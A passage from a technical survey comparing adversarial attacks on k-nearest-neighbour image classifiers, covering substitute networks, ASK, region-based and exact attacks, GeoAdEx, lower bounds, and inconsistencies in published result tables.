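$$\sum_x\Bigl[-\lambda\log q_t(x)+\sum_i p_i(x)\log\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x)}\Bigr],$$

with λ = 0.3. The first term teaches the block which label wins. The second, which they call consistency learning, teaches it by how much. A vote of 38 to 37 and a vote of 75 to 0 give the same label, but the first is much easier to overturn.

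Li and colleagues tested the two parts separately. The table shows k-NN's accuracy under attack, in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The iterative attack repeats small steps in the direction of the gradient's sign and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

| Data | Attack | Without the block | Block, label term only | Block, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
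| MNIST | one step | 44.48 | 15.79 | 15.28 |
| MNIST | iterative | 2.14 | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| SVHN | one step | 23.59 | 19.05 | 16.37 |
| SVHN | iterative | 15.26 | 12.87 | 9.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | one step | 23.23 | 17.85 | 11.87 |
| Fashion-MNIST | iterative | 5.82 | 9.66 | 7.54 |

SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. The second term always helps, though only slightly on MNIST. The block helps in every case except the iterative attack on Fashion-MNIST, where the gradient of the original network works better.

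They also attached the block to different layers of the MNIST network. It worked best on the layer that k-NN used, and nearly as well on the layer before it. Their attack was stronger than the same gradient methods without the block for every k they tested.

The block classifies ordinary MNIST images about as accurately as k-NN, at 98.75 per cent against 98.98. But this doesn't show that the two have the same decision boundary, since most ordinary images aren't close to either boundary. The block is a single fully connected layer, so its boundary between any two classes is flat in feature space. It can't reproduce the corners of the k-NN boundary, which is made of pieces of many bisectors.

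Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, apply the same idea to detectors that flag any part of an image whose features are far from those of stored normal examples. Their small network predicts the k-NN distance instead of the vote, because that distance is the detector's anomaly score.

### Comparing average distances to each class

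Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, return to an explicit formula. (ASK is short for adversarial soft k-nearest neighbour, and these are not the authors of the exact 1-NN attack.) For each class c, their attack selects the K points of that class nearest to the original input, called reference points. Let D̄_c be the average distance from the altered input to the reference points of class c. If the correct label is A, the attack maximises

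$$-\log\frac{e^{-\bar D_A/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{-\bar D_c/\tau}} .$$

The attack starts from a random point within a fixed ℓ∞ distance of the input and repeatedly steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, staying within that distance. A version that uses cosine similarity instead of distance works the same way.

In the soft nearest-neighbour classifier, the temperature moved the boundary. Here, with two classes, it doesn't. The loss simplifies to

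$$\log\bigl(1+e^{(\bar D_A-\bar D_B)/\tau}\bigr),$$

which increases with D̄_A − D̄_B for every τ. The temperature changes the size of the gradient but not its direction, and sign steps ignore the size unless it rounds to zero. With more classes, a low τ concentrates the attack on the closest other class, while a high τ spreads it over all of them.

This helps explain why the attack still works with a badly chosen temperature τ. On CIFAR-10 features, the best τ was 0.03. Values 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger weakened the attack, but it remained stronger than AdvKNN and Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack.

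The number of reference points can matter more. In the four-point example with K = 2, the reference points are the two points of each class. At z, the pushes away from a1 and a2 cancel, and the pulls towards b1 and b2 are equal, so the gradient points along (1, 1). An ℓ∞ attack on 3-NN then reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0.5) with the smallest possible ℓ∞ perturbation.

With K = 1, the reference points are a1 and b1. They lie in the same direction from z, so the gradient at z is exactly zero and the attack can move only because of its random start. It still can't target b2, which isn't a reference point. The 1-NN label changes only at an ℓ∞ distance of 1.600, compared with the minimum of 0.908.

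The ablations support this conclusion. With five reference points from the correct class, accuracy under attack was 42.3 per cent when the attack used one point from each other class and 36.9 per cent when it used three. Using nine lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Choosing the other-class points at random instead of by distance raised accuracy under attack from 35.1 to 46.4 per cent on one layer and from 36.7 to 39.2 per cent on another. Increasing the number of gradient steps from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

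This comparison of ASK with the two earlier attacks on 5-NN uses features from two layers of a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. Each attack could change every pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Layer | ASK | AdvKNN | Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third block | 35.1% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Fourth block | 36.7% | 50.5% | 50.8% |

ASK was also about 20 times faster. However, the comparison doesn't show that ASK is the strongest of these attacks, because it leaves out Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 version, which uses smaller perturbations than the 2019 one.

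ASK also works directly on pixels, but probably misses many successful perturbations. It left 5-NN with 76.4 per cent accuracy on MNIST when each pixel could change by up to 40 out of 255, or about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exact attack described earlier reduced the accuracy of 1-NN to 72.9 per cent with changes of only 0.1. Some of the difference could be because 5-NN is more robust than 1-NN.

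Wang and colleagues found that all 50 nearest neighbours in feature space had the same label for 86.9 per cent of the images on which ASK failed, compared with 22.9 per cent of those on which it succeeded. The failures are therefore mostly images deep inside their class, where ε* is likely to be large.

### How the failures show

An attack that fools only the substitute is easy to detect, because the real classifier still returns the old label. If the success rate is much higher on the substitute than on k-NN, the temperature may be too high or a trained block may be a poor imitation. A low success rate on both suggests vanishing gradients, which the size of the gradient at the first step will usually confirm.

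Stale guide samples are harder to notice, because the loss can keep falling while the label stays the same. A nearest neighbour of the final input that isn't among the guide samples, like a2 in the earlier example, is a sign that they are stale. If the loss jumps whenever the attack recomputes the guide samples, p is probably too large.

An attack stuck in a local minimum may still return a valid adversarial example, as the search over directions did when it stopped at 1.600, so checking the label doesn't reveal the problem. Trying different starting points can reveal it. If increasing q keeps producing shorter perturbations, the search has not converged. For k = 1, the attacker can also run the exact attack on a few inputs and measure the error.

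Failed attacks can also distort an average. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) report the mean perturbation for plain k-NN on MNIST for successful attacks only. The classifier was 95.74 per cent accurate without an attack.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Mean ℓ2 length of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Walk towards a class mean | 5.89% | 8.611 |
| Gradient, ℓ2 penalty | 9.89% | 6.565 |
| Gradient, ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 | 85.14% | 5.282 |

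The last attack has the smallest mean because it failed on about eight out of nine correctly classified images, and the ones it succeeded on were probably the easiest. Means over successes are comparable only if both attacks succeeded on the same inputs. Otherwise, the attacker can replace each failure with the distance to the nearest training point that k-NN labels differently, which is always a valid upper bound on the smallest perturbation. Another option is to count failures as infinite distances and report the median, which is finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs.

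## How tight the attacks are on real data

For 1-NN, the exact attack computes the minimum distance ε*, so we can measure how much larger the faster attacks' distances are. For larger k, the studies below do not compute ε*, and most of their tables only show which attack found the smaller distance. The smallest distance found may be close to ε* or well above it. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the upper bound on ε* is 1.7 times the lower bound.

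### What makes two averages comparable

The mean smallest perturbation for 1-NN on MNIST depends on the classes and training set used. Wang and colleagues find an exact mean of 1.491 with all ten digits and the full training set. Sitawarin and Wagner also run an exact attack and get 2.475, but their classifier only separates 3s from 5s and has 1,000 training images of each. With fewer images and only one other class, the nearest adversarial cell is usually farther away.

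The four main studies differ in other ways too:

| Study | Data | Attacker's norm | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, all pixels | ℓ2 | 100, correctly classified |
| Yang and colleagues | nine two-class datasets, images reduced to 25 features | ℓ∞ | 100, correctly classified |
| Sitawarin and Wagner | MNIST 3s and 5s, all pixels | ℓ2 | 200, classified correctly or not |
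| Sitawarin and colleagues | seven datasets with 2 to 54 features | ℓ2 | 100 random inputs in each of ten runs |

The norm matters most. For a 784-pixel image, a perturbation's ℓ2 norm can be up to 28 times its ℓ∞ norm.

Scaling matters as well, because doubling every coordinate doubles ε*. Yang and colleagues scale every feature to between 0 and 1. They also reduce images to 25 features by principal component analysis, which replaces the pixels with the combinations of pixels that vary most. They measure distances in these features rather than in pixels, so their Fashion-MNIST results can't be compared with those of Wang and colleagues.

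Misclassified inputs can lower the average perturbation size a lot if they count as zeros and the classifier is poor. Sitawarin and colleagues define success by the true label and don't say whether they leave out misclassified inputs. On one of their datasets, two overlapping clouds of random points, 3-NN labels only 66 per cent of the test inputs correctly. If the rest count as zeros, the average over correctly classified inputs is about 1.5 times the printed one. The ratio between two attacks' averages stays the same if both include the same zeros.

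Sitawarin and Wagner say they include misclassified inputs because Yang and colleagues do, but Yang and colleagues say they drew their test inputs from the correctly classified ones. Sitawarin and Wagner cite an earlier preprint of Yang and colleagues' paper, so the procedure may have changed between versions.

Failed attacks can also distort an average, as the previous section showed. Wang and colleagues avoid this by tuning every attack until it succeeds on all inputs. If the region-based attack's code doesn't check the final label, its averages for larger k could include failed attacks and be too small.

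Attacks with a fixed budget need separate treatment because they don't look for the smallest perturbation. Li and colleagues limit the perturbation's ℓ∞ size and report a mean ℓ2 size of 1.4909 on MNIST. This matches the true minimum of 1.491 for 1-NN almost exactly, but only by coincidence, since their classifier is a different one that adds up the votes of 75 neighbours at each of several layers of a neural network. Their attack also left 5.71 per cent of the images correctly classified.

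Running times depend on the computer and the code. Sitawarin and Wagner ran their gradient attack on a machine with a graphics processor, which suits gradient descent. Sitawarin and colleagues used no graphics processors, but the code for the region-based attack runs in parallel and has compiled parts, while the other attacks are plain Python. A large difference in running time may therefore be due as much to the programming as to the method.

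### One nearest neighbour: the error is known

Wang and colleagues give the cleanest comparison, because they run every attack on the same inputs and know the exact smallest perturbation for each input. The times are totals for 100 images.

| Method | MNIST mean | Difference from ε* | Time | Fashion-MNIST mean | Difference from ε* | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from bisectors | 1.370 | −8.1% | 102 s | 1.073 | −4.9% | 101 s |
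| Exact attack | 1.491 | 0 | 178 s | 1.128 | 0 | 131 s |
| First ten programs | 1.491 | 0.0% | 108 s | 1.128 | 0.0% | 66 s |
| First program only | 1.530 | +2.6% | 44 s | 1.142 | +1.2% | 38 s |
| Soft nearest-neighbour substitute | 1.616 | +8.4% | 164 s | 1.264 | +12.1% | 146 s |
| Best of ten straight lines | 1.755 | +17.7% | 512 s | 1.413 | +25.3% | 504 s |
| One straight line | 1.851 | +24.1% | 145 s | 1.446 | +28.2% | 116 s |
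| Walk towards a class mean | 4.561 | +206% | 41 s | 4.179 | +270% | 39 s |

On MNIST, the exact attack takes about as long as the soft substitute and about a third as long as trying ten lines, so those two heuristics save little or no time. If time is short, solving one program is nearly as fast as walking towards a class mean and finds a perturbation about a third as large.

The exact attack's total time works out to 1.8 seconds per MNIST image, compared with the 8.3 seconds given earlier. The 8.3-second experiment processed images one at a time, so the 1.8-second figure probably reflects parallel processing.

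Sitawarin and Wagner's results provide a second check on gradient attacks. On 3s and 5s, the average given earlier for their 2020 attack is 11 per cent above the exact value of 2.475, and the average for their 2019 attack is 39 per cent above it. Part of the difference may arise because their attack keeps pixel values within limits and Yang and colleagues' published programs don't.

Gradient attacks do much worse in Yang and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests on nine datasets. The table shows the ratio of each attack's average perturbation to ε* on its best and worst datasets.

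| Attack on 1-NN | Best dataset | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate region-based attack | 1.0 | 1.04 |
| Walk towards the nearest other-class point | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Search over directions using labels only | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Soft nearest-neighbour substitute | 1.5 | 6.4 |

The soft substitute overshoots by 8 to 12 per cent in one study and by 50 to 540 per cent in the other. The norm may partly explain the difference, since Sitawarin and Wagner have doubts about gradient attacks in ℓ∞. Tuning may also contribute, because Yang and colleagues kept the smoothing parameter at 1 for every dataset. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

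These nine datasets have at most 54 features each. On five of them, the approximate region-based attack matches the exact attack's average perturbation size to three decimal places, though it searches only a small share of the cells. Sitawarin and Wagner also found a match on images of 3s and 5s with all 784 pixels, where searching 50 regions gave the same average as the exact attack, 2.4753. So for k = 1, the cell with the smallest perturbation usually belongs to one of the closest points from another class.

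### How fast the exact attacks are

Three programs can compute ε* exactly for 1-NN, so they differ only in speed. Sitawarin and colleagues timed all three on their seven datasets.

| Dataset | Training points | Features | Yang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | GeoAdEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 490 | 14 | 72 s | 2 s | 17 s |
| Diabetes | 568 | 8 | 66 s | 2 s | 15 s |
| Fourclass | 662 | 2 | 59 s | 25 s | 39 s |
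| Covtype | 2,000 | 54 | 7,186 s | 10 s | 38 s |
| Gaussian | 10,000 | 20 | 9,109 s | 159 s | 476 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 12,000 | 25 | 18,461 s | 333 s | 19,307 s |
| Letters | 15,000 | 16 | 34,997 s | 78 s | 7,450 s |

Wang and colleagues' attack is the fastest on every dataset. On Covtype, it is about 700 times faster than the region-based attack. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute its speed to greedy coordinate ascent, which is much faster here than the commercial solver that Yang and colleagues use. But GeoAdEx also uses greedy coordinate ascent, and it is still up to 96 times slower than Wang and colleagues' attack.

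The largest of those gaps is on Letters, which has 26 classes. There, Wang and colleagues' programs need constraints for only about 577 same-class points, while the other two attacks use all 14,999 other training points. Wang and colleagues' screening also removes nearly all the programs. These reductions probably matter as much as the solver.

Sitawarin and colleagues write that GeoAdEx is faster than the region-based attack for k = 1. Their timings support this on six of the seven datasets, but on Fashion-MNIST GeoAdEx took about 5 per cent longer.

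### Larger k: attacks compared with each other

For k above 1, a smaller average shows that one attack is better than another. It doesn't show that either is close to ε*.

Yang and colleagues tested attacks on 3-NN on their nine datasets, and the approximate region-based attack had the smallest average perturbation on all of them. The best competitor's average was 5 per cent larger on Fourclass and 2.5 times as large on two classes of Fashion-MNIST. They concluded that the attack could be a strong baseline for k above 1. But they compared it only with the straight-line walk, the search over directions and the soft substitute, all of which had done badly against 1-NN. They left out Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack because it was designed for cosine distance.

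Sitawarin and Wagner then compared their 2020 attack with the region-based one on MNIST 3s and 5s:

| k | Region-based, approximate | Time | 2020 gradient attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.475 | 2 hours | 2.748 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 2.986 | 11 hours | 2.967 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 3.247 | 44 hours | 3.091 | 5 minutes |

The gradient attack's average perturbation is 11 per cent larger than the region-based attack's for k = 1, but 0.6 per cent smaller for k = 3 and 4.8 per cent smaller for k = 5. The difference at k = 3 could easily be chance, since the results come from a single set of test images and have no error margins. The trend is plausible, however, because the region-based attack searches 50 regions for every k.

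For k = 5, the gradient attack was about 500 times faster than the region-based attack. This ratio may not hold on smaller data, because the gradient attack ran on a graphics processor and the region-based attack solved optimization problems in 784 dimensions with almost 10,000 constraints each. The times are also hard to convert to seconds per image, because Sitawarin and Wagner describe evaluating 200 images but call the times totals over 100.

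### GeoAdEx on seven datasets

Sitawarin and colleagues compared GeoAdEx with all three earlier attacks for k = 3, 5 and 7. They averaged results over ten random training/test splits and gave 95 per cent confidence intervals, making this the most careful comparison for larger k discussed here.

In all 21 combinations of dataset and k, the 2020 gradient attack beat Wang and colleagues' heuristic, which beat the region-based attack. The table therefore compares GeoAdEx with the gradient attack. Negative numbers mean that GeoAdEx found a smaller average distance.

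| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | −14.0% | −2.9% | +0.5% |
| Covtype | −25.0% | −18.6% | −14.8% |
| Diabetes | −25.5% | −16.0% | −4.5% |
| Fourclass | −0.6% | −1.9% | −1.8% |
| Gaussian | −3.6% | −13.4% | −8.2% |
| Letters | −3.3% | −0.4% | +2.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | −2.9% | −1.0% | +1.8% |

These percentages come from the printed distances, which are inconsistent with two of the printed ratios. The average reductions are 11, 8 and 4 per cent for k = 3, 5 and 7, as the paper reports.

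Many of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The confidence intervals for the two attacks are clearly separated on Australian, Covtype and Diabetes for k = 3, and on Covtype, Diabetes and Gaussian for k = 5. For k = 7, they overlap on every dataset, though only barely on Covtype. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the attacks are equally good, especially if both were run on the same inputs, but the evidence for GeoAdEx is much stronger at k = 3 than at k = 7.

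The three losses at k = 7 are also odd because GeoAdEx starts with the gradient attack's result, so it can't do worse than that result on the same inputs. Either the gradient attack must have been weaker when it served as the starting point, or the random choices must have differed between the runs.

The running times suggest the first explanation. On Covtype, the gradient attack took 1,225 seconds by itself, while GeoAdEx took 727 seconds including its starting attack. This is possible only if the starting attack was a shorter version of the gradient attack. If so, running the full gradient attack first and keeping the better result would remove the losses but take more time.

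### Runtimes that do not add up

The times for larger k have a more serious problem. Sitawarin and colleagues print a block of times for each of k = 3, 5 and 7, and the three blocks are identical, down to the confidence intervals:

| Dataset | Gradient attack, 2020 | Region-based | Wang and colleagues | GeoAdEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 654 s | 8 s | 361 s | 3,351 s |
| Covtype | 1,225 s | 925 s | 363 s | 727 s |
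| Diabetes | 465 s | 9 s | 128 s | 1,987 s |
| Fourclass | 336 s | 7 s | 129 s | 1,424 s |
| Gaussian | 811 s | 599 s | 226 s | 2,525 s |
| Letters | 3,372 s | 1,555 s | 259 s | 4,030 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 972 s | 2,151 s | 272 s | 6,427 s |

Four attacks on seven datasets can't take exactly the same time for three values of k, so this looks like one set of results copied twice. The table doesn't show which k the results belong to, and it isn't reliable evidence of how the times grow with k.

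The table also contradicts the text. Sitawarin and colleagues write that the gradient attack is always the fastest, but in the table the region-based attack is fastest on the three smallest datasets and Wang and colleagues' heuristic is fastest on the other four. It is unclear whether the table or the text is wrong.

The region-based attack takes 8 seconds on Australian and 44 hours on MNIST. Australian has only 14 features and 490 training points, so the optimization problems the attack solves are small. The table has no evidence that gradient attacks save time on data of that size.

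A separate experiment avoids some of these problems by comparing the attacks at similar total running times. Sitawarin and colleagues varied each attack's settings on Australian, Covtype and Diabetes and plotted the average perturbation size against running time. With only about one second per input, at least one earlier attack was faster than GeoAdEx and found smaller perturbations on Australian and Diabetes. With more time, GeoAdEx's average perturbation was smaller than the next best attack's by 10 per cent on Australian, 15 per cent on Covtype and 20 per cent on Diabetes.

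This is better evidence than the table for choosing an attack at a given time limit, but it covers only three datasets with at most 2,000 training points. These datasets are also among those where GeoAdEx had done best for k = 3, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

### Why overlapping classes favour GeoAdEx

GeoAdEx's advantage is largest over the two attacks that choose cells or points by their training labels. When classes overlap, small adversarial cells often lie close to the input, and those attacks can miss them.

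Sitawarin and colleagues tested this with 5-NN on two clouds of normally distributed points in 20 dimensions. They placed the centres at α and −α along one axis and varied α from 0.3 to 1.5. To measure the overlap, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For these clouds it is

$$2\alpha^2,$$

so it ranged from 0.18 to 4.5. GeoAdEx's lead was largest when the divergence was small, and they report results up to five times better than the earlier attacks.

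GeoAdEx's lead depends heavily on the competitor. In the main experiment, where α is 0.5, the average perturbation for k = 5 is 4.4 times GeoAdEx's with the region-based attack and 3.0 times with Wang and colleagues' heuristic. It is only 1.15 times GeoAdEx's with the gradient attack, which doesn't depend on finding a cell around a suitable training point.

This dataset is also an extreme case. The clouds overlap so much that the best possible classifier would reach only 69 per cent accuracy, and 5-NN reaches 64. A large relative gain on such data is useful for testing an attack, but few people would deploy a classifier with that accuracy.

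On the real datasets, Sitawarin and colleagues had to estimate the divergence from samples. They again found that GeoAdEx clearly beat the region-based attack and Wang and colleagues' heuristic when the classes were close, as on Diabetes. On Fourclass, where the classes are far apart and k-NN is almost always right, Wang and colleagues' heuristic came within 4 per cent of GeoAdEx for k = 3, and the gradient attack came within 1 per cent.

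Each of these comparisons comes from a paper that introduced one of the attacks, and in each, the paper's own attack came out best or nearly best. The region-based attack came first in the paper that proposed it and last in the GeoAdEx comparison. Authors know their own attack's settings best and choose the datasets, so an independent test could rank the attacks differently.

### How large the remaining uncertainty is

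We need a lower bound for the same inputs to tell how close an attack comes to ε* for larger k. Wang and colleagues provide one for MNIST images of 8s and 0s. Sitawarin and colleagues' claim that no earlier approach gave both upper and lower bounds is therefore wrong for larger k as well as for k = 1. The table shows average distances over 100 correctly classified images.

| k | Lower bound | QP-greedy | Straight line to a group | Class mean | QP-greedy ÷ lower bound |
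|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 2.894 | 5.282 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 3.718 | 5.241 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 3.903 | 5.205 | 1.55 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 4.085 | 5.191 | 1.66 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 4.173 | 5.176 | 1.73 |

For k = 9, the average ε* is between 2.183 and 3.786. QP-greedy's average is therefore at most 73 per cent too large, and it could be nearly exact. Wang and colleagues call both bounds tight, which is reasonable for k = 1 but overstates how close the bounds are for k = 9.

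Between k = 1 and k = 9, the upper bound rises by 52 per cent and the lower bound falls by 4 per cent. The lower bound is getting looser if ε* grows with k on these images, and QP-greedy is getting worse if ε* stays about the same. It may also be that the bound is loosening and QP-greedy is getting worse.

For k = 1, most of the gap probably comes from the lower bound. In this case QP-greedy solves a single program. On the full MNIST data, the one-program attack was 2.6 per cent above the exact mean, while the lower bound was 8.1 per cent below it. We have no such check for larger k.

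In the earlier example, the attack was loose: QP-greedy returned 1.05, while the lower bound of 0.2 equalled ε*. The lower bound can also be loose. Suppose z is at 0 on a line, with A points at −1 and 1 and B points at −4, 3 and 9. For 3-NN, B can win only when the points at 1, 3 and 9 are the three nearest, which happens once z passes 4. QP-greedy finds the minimum perturbation of 4, but the lower bound is only 1.5.

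The bound is weak here because it considers the B points one at a time. The points at −4 and 3 each seem easy to bring into the vote, but both A points lie between them, so they can never both be among the three nearest. Moving the B point at 9 farther away increases ε* without limit but leaves the bound at 1.5.

The GeoAdEx comparison gives some idea of how much of the gap on real data comes from the attack. On two classes of Fashion-MNIST, Wang and colleagues' heuristic found perturbations that were on average 9 per cent larger than the best known average for k = 3 and 21 per cent larger for k = 7. The true errors are at least this large, because the best known average is an upper bound on the average smallest perturbation.

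If the heuristic were also 21 per cent above the best achievable attack on the 8s and 0s for k = 7, the upper bound would fall from 3.636 to about 3.0, and its ratio to the lower bound from 1.66 to 1.37. This estimate is rough because the datasets and their dimensions differ. It suggests that the attack accounts for a good part of the gap between the bounds, but does not explain the rest.

On Gaussian data with k = 7, the same heuristic's average perturbation is 3.7 times as large as GeoAdEx's, so the 73 per cent limit found for 8s and 0s doesn't carry over to other data. A limit for another dataset has to come from a lower bound computed on that dataset. The bisector bound for odd k would be enough.
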